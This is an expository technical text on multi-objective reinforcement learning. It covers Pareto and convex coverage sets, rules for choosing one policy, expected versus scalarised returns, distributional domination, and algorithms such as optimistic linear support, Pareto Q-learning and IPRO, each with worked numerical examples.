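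Hayes and colleagues also warn that a random policy might open a dam's gates and drain the reservoir. This is a weaker argument against randomness, because a deterministic policy can carry the same risk if the rainfall is random. Either kind of policy can have a good average and still produce a disastrous outcome, which is a reason to look at single outcomes as well.

If a ban on random policies is justified, maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights still gives only undominated policies, as Qiu and colleagues prove, but it may miss some undominated policies.

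### Which set of policies is enough?

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by whether the user's utility is a weighted sum or is known only to increase with each objective, whether the agent may randomize, and whether the user needs one policy or several.

One policy is enough if the utility function is known before the computation starts, but several are useful if it becomes known only later. For example, a transport authority may have to weigh delays against pollution using a price for pollution credits that changes daily. If planning takes too long to repeat every day, the authority can compute a best policy for each possible price in advance. Several policies also help a committee that cannot agree on weights, or cannot quantify the harm a new railway line would do to the scenery.

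A coverage set for weighted sums is called a convex coverage set, and it can be much smaller than a Pareto coverage set. The classification then looks like this, where "simple" means deterministic and dependent only on the current state:

| Utility | Random policies | One policy needed | Several policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | allowed or not | one simple policy | convex coverage set of simple policies |
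| Any increasing function | not allowed | one deterministic policy, possibly time-varying | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including time-varying ones |
| Any increasing function | allowed | a mixture of simple policies | convex coverage set of simple policies |

Only one of the six cases requires a full Pareto coverage set, the one in which the user needs several policies, the utility may be non-linear, and stochastic policies are not acceptable. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising because Pareto optimality is the most common solution concept in the field.

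When the weights are known, the problem has a single reward, and some simple policy is optimal for it. If the agent may randomize, mixtures of these policies make up the rest of the Pareto front.

However, the user must be free to make these mixtures. In White's example, {A, B} is a convex coverage set. A user whose utility is the smaller of the two returns gets 0 from either policy alone, but 5 from an even mixture at γ = 0.9. The mixture must also combine neighbouring policies on the front, or another policy may dominate it.

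Remembering past rewards can help too. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent arrives at a state after collecting either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and must then choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). Utility is again the smaller total. Suppose both histories are equally likely and there is no discounting. Always choosing (4, 4) gives an average return of (8, 5.5), with utility 5.5. An agent that remembers can choose (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3), for an average of (6, 6) and utility 6. But an agent without memory that chooses by tossing a fair coin also averages (6, 6), so when utility depends on average returns, memory helps only deterministic agents. If utility depends on each run separately, memory matters more, because the agent that remembers has an average utility of 6 and the one that tosses a coin has 4.75.

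### Starting from the user or from the front

Roijers and colleagues propose a utility-based approach, which derives the required set of policies from what is known about the user. They contrast it with an axiomatic approach, which takes the Pareto front as the solution from the start. They assume that somebody must eventually choose one policy, and that this choice reduces each return vector to a single judgement, explicitly or implicitly. Hayes and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. The designer first collects what is known about the user's utility and decides which policies are acceptable, then determines which set to compute and which algorithm to use. If several policies remain, the designer also needs a way for the user to choose among them.

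Computing only a convex coverage set saves work when the utility is known to be a weighted sum. If a mining company sells everything at market prices, its utility is a weighted sum, and it can ignore a site that is never the most profitable. Computing only this set is risky if the weighted sum is just a convenient guess, because the owner will never see the mixed site and so cannot correct the mistake.

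A more basic objection is that a suitable utility function may not exist. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) points out that no utility function represents some preferences, and that some utility functions have no best policy. In one of its examples, the agent may mix A and B, and a return (x, y) has utility 1/|x − y|, or 0 if x = y. The closer a mixture is to even, the higher its utility, but the even mixture has utility 0, so no mixture is best. This function counts as strictly increasing on the available returns, because no mixture of A and B dominates another. The paper also proves that a continuous utility function always has a best policy from any given state. Few real users have preferences that jump like this, so the example is hardly a reason to abandon the utility-based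 approach, though it is a reason to check its assumptions.

### Rules for choosing one policy

A strictly increasing rule never ranks a dominated policy above the policy that dominates it. The common rules differ in how they treat ties and in which parts of the front the user can reach by changing their parameters. The last column shows what each rule selects in White's example, first among the three constant policies and then with mixtures allowed.

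| Rule | Is its choice always undominated? | Can it reach every undominated return? | Choice at c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal positive weights in the example | yes | yes with random policies, not always without | A or B; any mixture of A and B |
| Tchebycheff distance, equal weights | only if the best return is unique | yes | C; even mixture |
| Worst-off objective | not if there are ties | no | C; even mixture |
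| Nash product | yes, if a positive product is possible | no | C; even mixture |
| Fairness-weighted sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | yes | no | C; even mixture |
| Lexicographic order, first objective first | yes | no | A; A |

The Tchebycheff rule minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ), from a reference point z that the user sets slightly above the best achievable return on each objective. An undominated return J\* minimizes this maximum when each weight is proportional to 1/(zᵢ − J\*ᵢ), which makes all its weighted shortfalls equal. A return with a smaller maximum would then be better than J\* on every objective, which is impossible because J\* is undominated. This argument needs no mixtures, so it also works for deterministic policies. In White's example with z = (1, 1), equal weights give C a score of 1/3 and A and B a score of 1/2, so the rule selects C.

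Qiu and colleagues prefer this rule even when the agent may randomize, because it gives the user more control. An equally weighted sum gives every mixture of A and B the same score, but Tchebycheff weights (w, 1 − w) select the mixture that plays A with probability w.

Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from z can produce a tie between a dominated action and the one that dominates it. In the five-action example of Qiu and colleagues, (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2). With z = (0.9, 0.8) and weights (0.9, 0.1), both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.09, so the rule may return the dominated action. Adding a small multiple ε of the sum of the weighted shortfalls breaks the tie in favor of (0.8, 0.7). But if ε is too large, the rule behaves more like a weighted sum and can again miss part of the Pareto front.

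The maximum also makes training harder. As Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) explain in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, only the objective with the largest shortfall affects each update of a neural network, and the updates jump when another objective takes its place. A smooth version avoids the jumps by minimizing

μ log Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/μ).

For small μ, this is close to the largest shortfall, and for large μ it ranks policies like a weighted sum. In White's example with equal weights, μ = 0.1 gives C a score of 0.40 and the others 0.50, so C wins because lower scores are better. At μ = 1, C scores 1.03 and the others 0.97, so C loses, and no other weights make it win. Murillo-González and colleagues therefore adjust μ during training, smoothing more when the objectives pull the network in conflicting directions. They use the method on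 a robot that must search an area while limiting its exposure. The theorem about positive weights doesn't rule out gaps in the front here, because a network of fixed size can represent only some policies.

The worst-off objective rule maximizes the smallest entry of the return vector. Grand-Clément notes that this entry equals the lowest weighted sum over all possible weights, so the rule protects against an opponent who chooses the weights after seeing the policy. The policy it chooses is always weakly Pareto-optimal but can be dominated. For example, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) tie, although the second dominates the first. Choosing the tied policy with the largest sum of entries prevents this. Because the rule has no parameters, it can still reach only a small part of the front, and it makes sense only if the objectives have comparable units.

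The **Nash product** multiplies the returns, measured as gains over some baseline. This avoids the problem of units, since doubling one objective's scale doubles every product. The product is strictly increasing as long as all the gains are positive. At c = 0, however, A, B and C all have a product of 0, so the rule does not exclude C even though it is dominated. Giving the objectives different exponents lets the user reach more of the front. If the agent may randomize, suitable exponents reach every undominated return whose entries are all positive. This can fail if policies must be deterministic. For example, no exponents select (1.5, 1.5) when the other available returns are (1, 4) and (4, 1).

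A **fairness-weighted sum** assigns weights by rank instead of by objective. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest return, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. All the weights are positive, so the sum is strictly increasing. Swapping the returns of two objectives leaves the sum unchanged. Moving some return from an objective with a higher return to one with a lower return raises the sum if the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them.

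Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) use this rule in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to explain why random policies can be fairer. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, A and B each score 0.3 and C scores 1/3. The even mixture of A and B has an average return of (0.5, 0.5), so it scores 0.5. In general, the score of an average return is at least as high as the average of the scores. The mixture is fair only on average. If the agent chooses between A and B with a single coin toss at the start of a run, one objective gets nothing in that run.

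The example also contradicts one of their propositions, that a convex coverage set always contains a best policy for this rule. The set {A, B} contains no best policy unless mixtures of A and B count as members. The proof finds a best policy for each ordering of the objectives separately. But the fairness score is a policy's lowest weighted sum over all orderings, and the set may have no member that maximizes this lowest sum.

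Siddique and colleagues also tested learning algorithms on three simulated tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering resources, and advertising seven products. In the first two, adding random choice to an algorithm that already tracked past rewards raised its fairness score further. In resource gathering, the random version had more unequal returns but scored higher because it collected more overall, so a higher fairness score does not always mean greater equality.

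Under a lexicographic order, the agent maximizes the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Any policy that dominated the chosen policy would rank higher, so the chosen policy is undominated. But with two objectives, this rule can reach at most two points of the Pareto front, one for each order of importance.

The lexicographic order is the standard example of a preference without a utility function. If a function u represented it, u(x, 1) would have to exceed u(x, 0) for every x, and the intervals between these values could not overlap for different x. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, but there are more real values of x than rational numbers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues observe that a utility function can still have the same best policy as the lexicographic order. For example, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), both the lexicographic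 order and the sum 10x + y put (1, 1) first. However, the sum ranks the mixture (0.95, 1) above (1, 0), and the lexicographic order ranks it below.

### Why non-linear rules break ordinary reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning values a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Non-linear rules for combining the objectives generally don't preserve this structure, but a weighted sum does, because weighting the total return gives the same number as weighting each reward and then adding.

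Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with the Tchebycheff rule, written as a score to maximize, with z = (3, 3), weights (0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.01 and no discounting. Suppose the agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total is (3, 3), which scores 0. Scoring the two rewards separately gives −1.5 − 0.015 = −1.515 for each, and these scores add up to −3.03.

Scoring each step separately can lead to a different choice than scoring the total reward. In White's original units, playing C twice earns (1, 1) each time. Scored separately, these rewards add up to −2.04, compared with −3.03 for playing A and B once each. But C's total, (2, 2), scores −0.51, while the total for A and B reaches the reference point and scores 0. An agent that scored each step separately would therefore play C twice and miss the better plan.

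The same problem arises when an agent ignores the rewards it has already collected. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, an agent has collected (10, 0) and can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5). The fairness score gives weight 0.8 to the smaller reward and 0.2 to the larger. If the agent counts only future rewards, it chooses (5, 5), which scores 5, over (0, 10), which scores 2. But (0, 10) is the better choice because it brings the total to (10, 10), which scores 10, while (5, 5) brings it to (15, 5), which scores 7.

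With a non-linear utility function, the best policy may also depend on where the evaluation starts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe a process in which an agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility is √(x² + 1) + y/20, where x and y are the total rewards for the two objectives. From the start, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), so choosing (3, 1) is better, by 4.17 to 4.16. From the second state, (2, 20) is better, by 3.24 to 3.21. An agent that planned to choose (3, 1) will therefore switch to (2, 20) if it recalculates at the second state and counts only future rewards.

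One remedy is to make a state's value also depend on the time and the reward accumulated so far, which Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) do by extending the Bellman equation. Their method maximizes the average utility of single runs, and the resulting policies vary over time. For average returns, a planner that knows the process can instead search over occupancy measures, on which the return depends linearly. Roijers and colleagues describe a linear program of this kind for the Tchebycheff rule. But such programs can return random policies, so they don't solve the problem when only deterministic policies are acceptable. Qiu and colleagues, whose learning algorithms have the same limitation, leave an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open question.

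## Should domination compare average returns or single outcomes?

Domination, as defined so far, compares return vectors, which are averages over all possible runs. This suits a delivery company whose vans make thousands of trips. But a patient who has one operation gets a single outcome, which may be very different from the average. If single outcomes matter, domination has to compare whole distributions of outcomes, and it then rules out far fewer policies.

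### The utility of the average and the average utility

Let G be the discounted total reward vector that a policy collects in one run, or its outcome for short. G is random, and its average is the return vector J(π) = E[G]. A utility function u can score the policy in two ways:

- utility of the average: u(E[G])
- average utility: E[u(G)]

The literature calls these "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns".

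Suppose the agent in the three-action example acts only once, c = 1/3, and the utility is the reward of the worst-off objective.

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Average outcome | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between A and B | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The ranking reverses because every outcome of the coin flip gives zero return on one objective, which the average doesn't show. Roijers and colleagues get the same reversal when the utility is the product of the two objectives.

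Choosing at random between policies at the start of a run never raises the average utility above that of the best policy, because the mixture's average utility is the average of its members' average utilities.

If the agent acts repeatedly, its average utility depends on when it tosses the coin. Take γ = 0.9 and multiply the returns by 1 − γ, so that C still scores 1/3. Tossing once and repeating the chosen action forever gives an average utility of 0. Tossing at every step gives about 0.41, because most runs then contain a reasonable share of both actions. Both policies have the same average return vector, so comparing those vectors cannot distinguish them.

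For weighted sums the two criteria always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

w·E[G] = E[w·G]

With weights w and 1 − w, for example, the coin flip scores 1/2 either way.

The two criteria can also rank policies differently when a user prefers extreme outcomes to balanced ones. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, use the utility x² + y², which favors extremes. One lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and another pays (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery has the higher utility of the average, 18 against 12.02. The second has the higher average utility, 19.4 against 19, because of the small chance of a 10. A user who maximizes average utility therefore prefers the second lottery, even though its average, (1.9, 2.9), is worse on both objectives than the first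 lottery's (3, 3).

### Which criterion suits which problem?

Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the average return when a policy runs many times and its returns accumulate, for example when the same user benefits from every run. They recommend the average of each run's utility when the policy runs only a few times or each run serves a different person. The number of runs alone therefore doesn't determine which to use, since a hospital may apply one treatment policy to thousands of patients, but each patient gets one outcome. If one patient gets strong relief with severe side effects and the next gets neither, the averages may look excellent while both patients are unhappy.

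The right criterion for a system can depend on the rules it operates under. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues describe a power plant whose emissions vary from day to day. If regulators limit the total for the year, its operator should compare policies by average emissions. If they fine the plant for every day above a limit, the operator should compare policies by each day's emissions. In practice, the choice often follows the conventions of a field. Hayes and colleagues note in their practical guide that multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly uses the utility of the average return, while game theory mostly uses the average utility of single outcomes.

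Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third criterion, which applies the utility function to the reward at every step and sums the results. They argue that one problem may need all three. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances every day for a month. The utility of a worker's dose falls to half its maximum at 25 units in a day, or at 400 units in a month. If the most experienced worker always does the most toxic task, the average daily doses can be as low as 17.5, 10 and 8, but 17.5 a day adds up to 525 over 30 days, well above 400. A colleague who takes over that task for a day receives 28 or 56 units on average, which is above 25. Mertens and colleagues found that each criterion leads to a different policy, and that combining all three leads to another. They know of no earlier method that optimizes for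 several timescales at once.

### Domination between distributions

When policies are judged by average utility, a policy can still be the best choice even if its average return vector is dominated. For example, the coin flip's average return dominates C's, but a user who cares about whichever objective does worst is right to choose C.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define domination through the users themselves. Policy π′ stochastically dominates π if their outcome distributions differ and

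E[u(G′)] ≥ E[u(G)] for every non-decreasing utility function u,

where G′ and G are the outcomes of π′ and π. A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy stochastically dominates it.

An equivalent condition, which is easier to picture, is that the runs of the two policies can be paired so that, in every pair, the outcome of π′ is at least as good on every objective. To dominate C in the one-step example, a policy would therefore need an outcome of at least (c, c) in every run, which is impossible if it sometimes plays A or B. So C is undominated for every c above 0, even if the agent may randomize, whereas C is dominated for every c below 1/2 when average returns are compared.

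Stochastic domination rules out no policy in this example when c is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a user's utility is xᵏ + yᵏ with k = ln 2 / ln(1/c), which is about 0.63 at c = 1/3. A, B and C each give a utility of 1, and every mixture of them averages 1, so every policy is optimal for this user. Cai and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest average utility for some strictly increasing utility function is always distributionally Pareto-optimal.

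Nobody can check every utility function one by one, so Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues compare cumulative distribution functions instead. For each vector v, let F(v) be the probability that a policy's outcome is at most v on every objective. Lower values are better because they mean that poor outcomes are rarer. They say that π′ dominates π if its F is never higher than π's and is lower for at least one v. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) also requires that F is never higher, but adds that at least one objective, taken alone, must have a strictly better distribution.

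Comparing these functions is equivalent to checking all non-decreasing utilities only when there is one objective. For example, another policy might yield (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. At (0, 0), F is 0 for the coin flip between A and B and 1/2 for this policy, and the coin flip's F is nowhere higher, so the coin flip dominates in the sense of Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues. But a user who cares only about the lower of the two returns gets 0 from the coin flip and 1/2 on average from the other policy. If the coin flip's outcome (1, 0) is changed to (1.1, 0), the coin flip has a better distribution than the other policy on the first objective, so it also dominates in the sense of Röpke and colleagues, but this user still prefers the other policy.

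Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues state their guarantee for all increasing utility functions, but their proof depends on an extra assumption:

∂²u/∂x∂y ≤ 0

Under this assumption, a gain on one objective is worth no more when the return on the other is high. Röpke and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that the guarantee can fail without the assumption, and they include it in their own theorem. It rules out utilities equal to the product of the returns or to the lowest return, which are natural choices for balancing objectives. A patient may well value comfort more if the treatment also works, which would violate the assumption.

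### How much larger are the new sets?

Every Pareto-optimal policy is also distributionally Pareto-optimal. If π′ stochastically dominates π, pairing their runs shows that π′ has an average return at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so π′ also dominates π in the ordinary sense. Röpke and colleagues prove the same result for their version. The version of Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues can remove a Pareto-optimal policy, but only in favor of another with the same average returns. The coin flip and the policy yielding (0, 0) or (1, 1) are such a pair, since both average (1/2, 1/2).

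A policy can be undominated when single outcomes are compared without being Pareto-optimal. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues tested a learning algorithm on a single choice among five actions, only one of which is Pareto-optimal. That action returns (5, 4) with probability 0.6 and (0, 1) otherwise, averaging (3, 2.8). Their set of undominated actions also includes one that returns (2, 0) with probability 0.7 and (4, 5) otherwise, averaging (2.6, 1.5). Someone who needs at least 2 on the first objective always gets it from this action, but only 60% of the time from the Pareto-optimal one. The algorithm took about 100,000 trials to identify the two actions reliably.

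Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set, which leaves out any policy dominated by a random mixture of others. This is safe for users who satisfy their assumption, because if the mixture has a higher average utility than the policy, at least one of its members must too, although which one may differ between users. The smaller set need not contain the whole Pareto front. Suppose the only allowed policies yield (1, 5), (5, 1), and an even chance of (1, 3) or (3, 1). The third policy averages (2, 2), which neither of the others dominates, so it is on the Pareto front. But an even mixture of the other two dominates it, so the smaller set leaves it out.

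Röpke and colleagues compared the sizes of these sets on randomly generated decision processes with two objectives, using five processes of each size. The percentages are shares of the distributionally undominated policies.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, actions, steps | 5, 2, 3 | 10, 3, 5 | 15, 4, 7 |
| Distributionally undominated policies, on average | 13 | 372 | 639 |
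| Not dominated by a mixture either | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| Pareto-optimal | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| Not Pareto-dominated by a mixture | 36% | 3% | 1% |

The counts are approximate because the algorithm merged similar distributions whenever a set grew too large. Even with this merging, the average running time rose from 81 seconds for the small processes to 17 hours for the large ones.

Few people could choose sensibly from a list of 639 policies, but keeping only the Pareto-optimal ones can exclude the policy that is best for a user. In one of the processes, a user whose utility is the product of the objectives could get an average utility of 34.87 from the best Pareto-optimal policy and 49.59 from a Pareto-dominated one. For a user whose utility is the value of the worst-off objective, the averages were 5.37 and 6.49, and the same dominated policy was best. Neither utility satisfies the assumption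 behind the method, so the algorithm may have discarded even better policies.

### Why the agent may need to remember past rewards

With average utility, the best action in a given state can depend on what the agent has already collected. The table shows this for the earlier example from Roijers and colleagues, in which the utility is the smaller of the two totals.

| Already collected | Total after (4, 4) | Total after (0, 5) |
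|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (9, 4), utility 4 | (5, 5), utility 5 |
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), utility 7 | (3, 8), utility 3 |

If both rows are equally likely, an agent that remembers can get an average utility of 6 by picking the better option in each row. An agent without memory does best by always choosing (4, 4), which gives an average utility of 5.5.

Cai and colleagues make such problems solvable by ordinary reinforcement learning. They add the time and the rewards collected so far, z, to the state, and replace the reward vector at step t with a single number:

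γ⁻ᵗ [u(zₜ₊₁) − u(zₜ)]

Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, which cancels the first factor. When the agent adds up the rewards, every intermediate utility also cancels, leaving the utility of the final total minus a constant. In the example, an agent that has collected (5, 0) has a utility of 0, so adding (4, 4) gives a reward of 4 and adding (0, 5) gives a reward of 5. An agent that has collected (3, 3) has a utility of 3, so adding (4, 4) gives a reward of 4 and adding (0, 5) gives a reward of 0.

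The enlarged problem has a single reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal. This user therefore loses nothing if random policies are banned, as long as the agent is allowed to remember its past rewards. But the enlarged problem has many more states. In the earlier example with 20 successive choices between Up and Down, the agent can end up with any of 1,048,576 different totals.

Cai and colleagues used this method to train 20 policies, each for a different utility function, on each of five simulated tasks. They then drew 100 random requirements for the outcome and measured how likely the most suitable policy was to meet each one. For a one-legged hopping robot, the average probability was 76%, compared with 47% for the best rival method. The lead was smaller on three other tasks, and the fifth was a tie. The comparison may favor the method, because the range of the requirements came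 from outcomes that its own policies had achieved. The method also beat its rivals on weighted sums in four of the five tasks. The two criteria agree for weighted sums, so part of its advantage probably doesn't come from considering single outcomes.

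## How is the set of undominated policies computed and checked?

When domination compares average returns, a linear program can test one policy against every random mixture of the policies found so far. Let v₁, …, vₘ be the return vectors of those policies and J the return vector of the candidate. The program looks for the mixture that beats the candidate by the largest margin t on every objective at once:

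maximize t, subject to Σ λₖvₖ ≥ J + (t, …, t), λ ≥ 0 and Σ λₖ = 1.

In the three-action example with c = 0.6, a candidate that plays A three quarters of the time and B one quarter has a per-step return of (0.75, 0.25). An even mixture of A and C returns (0.8, 0.3), so t is at least 0.05. No mixture does better. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, A and C both score 0.6, B scores 0.4 and the candidate scores 0.55. A mixture that beat the candidate by more than 0.05 on both objectives would score above 0.6, but no mixture can score higher than the best single action. A linear-programming solver returns such weights together with t, so anyone can check the answer by hand.

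If t is positive, the candidate is dominated. If t is negative, the candidate is not dominated, because it beats every known policy at the weights the solver returns. For example, if only A and B are known, C gives t = −0.1, because with equal weights C scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5. If t is exactly 0, the candidate may or may not be dominated. Of the five actions discussed earlier, (0.8, 0.2) has t = 0, although (0.8, 0.7) dominates it. The earlier linear program, which maximizes the total margin, settles such cases.

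Passing the test shows only that the policies on the list don't dominate the candidate. If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, the program can cover all policies by searching over occupancy measures instead of mixtures. With ten states and three actions, the test then has 31 variables, one for each state-action pair and one for t, although there are 59,049 deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas use the same idea to write the multi-objective problem as a linear program with several objectives.

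If the agent may not randomize, the candidate has to be compared with each allowed policy separately, because this test can reject a policy that no allowed policy dominates. At c = 1/3, for example, it rejects C with t = 1/6, although C is undominated among the three constant policies.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues score learned policies by a related number, the distance to the nearest point of the front, measured as the largest difference on any objective. For a dominated policy, this distance is at least t and can be larger. The action (0.8, 0.2) is 0.5 away from (0.8, 0.7), so checking the distance catches a dominated policy that t alone would miss.

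### When the returns are estimates

If returns are estimated from a limited number of runs, noise can make good policies look dominated. Suppose a hundred policies have the same true return, and each is estimated separately, with independent noise on two objectives. On average, only 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5 of them will look undominated. The estimates for those policies will also tend to be too high, because the policies were selected for having favorable noise.

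A safer rule is to discard a policy only when the margin exceeds the possible error. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the computed t is within 2e of the true one. For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

e ≤ √( ln(2md/δ) / (2n) )

after n runs of each of m policies with d objectives. With four policies, two objectives and δ = 0.05, a measured margin of 0.05 is conclusive only after about 4,600 runs of each policy. No number of runs can show that a policy is exactly undominated, since a true margin of zero and a tiny positive one produce almost the same data.

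Domination is harder to check during learning, because the algorithm compares estimates that are still changing. The estimate for a frequently tried action reaches its true value early, so the algorithm can eliminate a better action that the agent has tried only a few times. d'Almeida and Mossé (2026) call this spurious domination in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*.

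### Solving for well-chosen weights

The simplest way to find many undominated policies is to solve the single-reward problem for many weights, but a fixed grid of weights wastes effort in some places and misses corners in others. Optimistic linear support chooses the weights as it goes. With two objectives and weight w on the first, it works like this:

1. Solve for w = 1 and w = 0, using the other objective to break ties.
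2. For each pair of neighbouring policies found so far, compute the weight at which they score the same.
3. For each such weight, compute the highest score that an undiscovered policy could still have.
4. Solve at the weight with the largest possible improvement. A better policy creates two new weights to try. If there is none, the edge between the two neighbours is complete.
5. Stop when no weights are left, or when the largest possible improvement is small enough.

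The table follows the method through the three-action example at c = 0.6.

| Weight w | Best known score | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | unknown | A |
| 0 | none | unknown | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | C, scoring 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.68 | nothing new |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | nothing new |

The best score is a convex function of w because it is the maximum of several straight lines, and the bounds in the third column rely on this. The best score is 0.6 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1, so at w = 0.6 it can be at most 0.68, the height of the straight line between those two points. A user who tolerates a loss of 0.1 could therefore stop after three solves.

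With two objectives and a front of N corners, where N is at least 2, the method needs at most 2N − 1 solves, because each solve finds a corner or completes an edge. With an exact solver, it finds every corner, which gives a convex coverage set of deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. It never finds C at c = 1/3, because no weights make C optimal. With more objectives, each new policy can create many new weights to try, and Li and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for bookkeeping grows with N².

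### Learning sets of vectors

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action: the estimated return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, replace that number with a set of return vectors. Their algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, needs no model of the process and no weights:

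1. In state s, take action a and observe the reward vector and the next state s′.
2. Update the average reward for (s, a).
3. Collect the return vectors of all the actions in s′, delete the dominated ones and store the rest with (s, a).
4. To get the return vectors for (s, a), multiply each stored vector by γ and add the average reward.

The algorithm stores the average reward and the later returns separately because the set for s′ changes during learning. Vectors appear and disappear, so the algorithm cannot reliably match each old vector with the new one that should update it.

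After learning, the user picks a vector at the start and the agent must track it. In an example from the paper, without discounting, the user picks (2.2, 0.4). The first action has an average reward of (0.2, 0), so the agent's next action must be one whose set contains the remaining (2.0, 0.4). If the agent picked any locally undominated action in each state, the whole policy could be dominated, like that of the driver who went slowly on the motorway and fast in town.

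When an action can lead to several next states, the algorithm keeps a set of vectors for each of those states. It then forms every possible combination of one vector from each set, weighting each vector by how often its state has followed the action. Two next states with 100 vectors each give up to 10,000 combinations.

Pareto Q-learning tries to find the Pareto front of deterministic policies that can vary over time, including those that no weighted sum finds. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that it converges because White's procedure, which repeatedly deletes dominated vectors, also converges, but they give no formal proof. They also restrict it to tasks that end. In the three-action example with c below 1/2, every sequence of A and B is undominated, and at γ = 0.9 no two sequences have the same return. The number of vectors therefore doubles with each step, reaching 1,024 after 10 steps and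 more than a billion after 30.

d'Almeida and Mossé adapt this kind of learning to tasks that never end. Their algorithm labels each trajectory so that the agent can follow it without recomputing a target, and it detects when a trajectory has closed into a cycle. It also treats the length of a trajectory as an extra objective. Otherwise a long trajectory could eliminate a short one merely because it has had more steps in which to collect rewards.

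### Walking from corner to corner

Neighbouring corners of the front usually differ in the action at a single state, so an algorithm that has one corner can find the next ones nearby. Li and colleagues turn this into a search for a known process:

1. Solve one single-reward problem with any positive weights. The resulting deterministic policy is the first corner.
2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state, and discard the dominated ones.
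3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining returns and the current one, and keep the faces that meet at the current corner.
4. Keep the faces that lie on the front. If a face does not, check its edges and other lower-dimensional parts.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each new corner until none is left.

Optimistic linear support solves a full decision problem at every step. This search solves only one in total, then evaluates |S|(|A| − 1) policies per corner, one for each alternative action in each state. Evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding the best one. The search also returns the edges and larger faces of the front, so it finds the undominated random policies as well as the deterministic ones. In tests with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three objectives, it found every face of the true front. With four objectives, its running time grew much more slowly than that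 of optimistic linear support as the problems got larger.

The guarantee assumes that the process can start in any state. Suppose instead that a van always starts at its depot, where waiting forever earns (1, 0). If it drives off, it reaches a junction with a good lane that earns (0, 1) and a bad lane that earns nothing. The search may begin with the policy "wait at the depot, take the bad lane at the junction". Changing only the lane doesn't affect the return, because the van never leaves the depot, and changing only the depot action sends the van into the bad lane, which is dominated. The search can therefore stop at the corner (1, 0) and miss the corner (0, 1).

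Ties cause a milder problem. In the earlier speed and safety table, the search can get from "fast everywhere" to "slow everywhere" only through a policy that is not a corner. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suggest that their path theorem, which allows such intermediate policies, could extend this kind of search to more problems.

### Splitting the return space

Neither of the two methods based on the polytope finds all the undominated policies when randomizing is ruled out. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, search the space of returns directly, with an algorithm called iterated Pareto referent optimisation, or IPRO:

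1. Maximize and minimize each objective separately. The results define a box that contains the whole front.
2. Choose a reference point at the lower corner of an unexplored region.
3. Look for an undominated policy that beats the reference point on every objective.
4. If there is one, discard all the returns that it dominates, and all those that beat it on every objective, which are impossible. If there is none, discard everything above the reference point.
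5. Stop when the remaining regions are so small that any missing return must be within a tolerance τ of a known one.

White's example shows how this differs from weighting. Among the three constant policies at c = 1/3, step 1 finds A and B and the box from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first reference point is (0, 0), and the algorithm finds C from it because C is the only policy above it on both objectives. Two rectangles remain, from (1/3, 0) to (1, 1/3) and from (0, 1/3) to (1/3, 1). The far corner of the first is 1/3 away from A, and the far corner of the second is 1/3 away from B, so every undiscovered undominated return is within 1/3 of a known one. Two more searches find nothing, and the front is complete.

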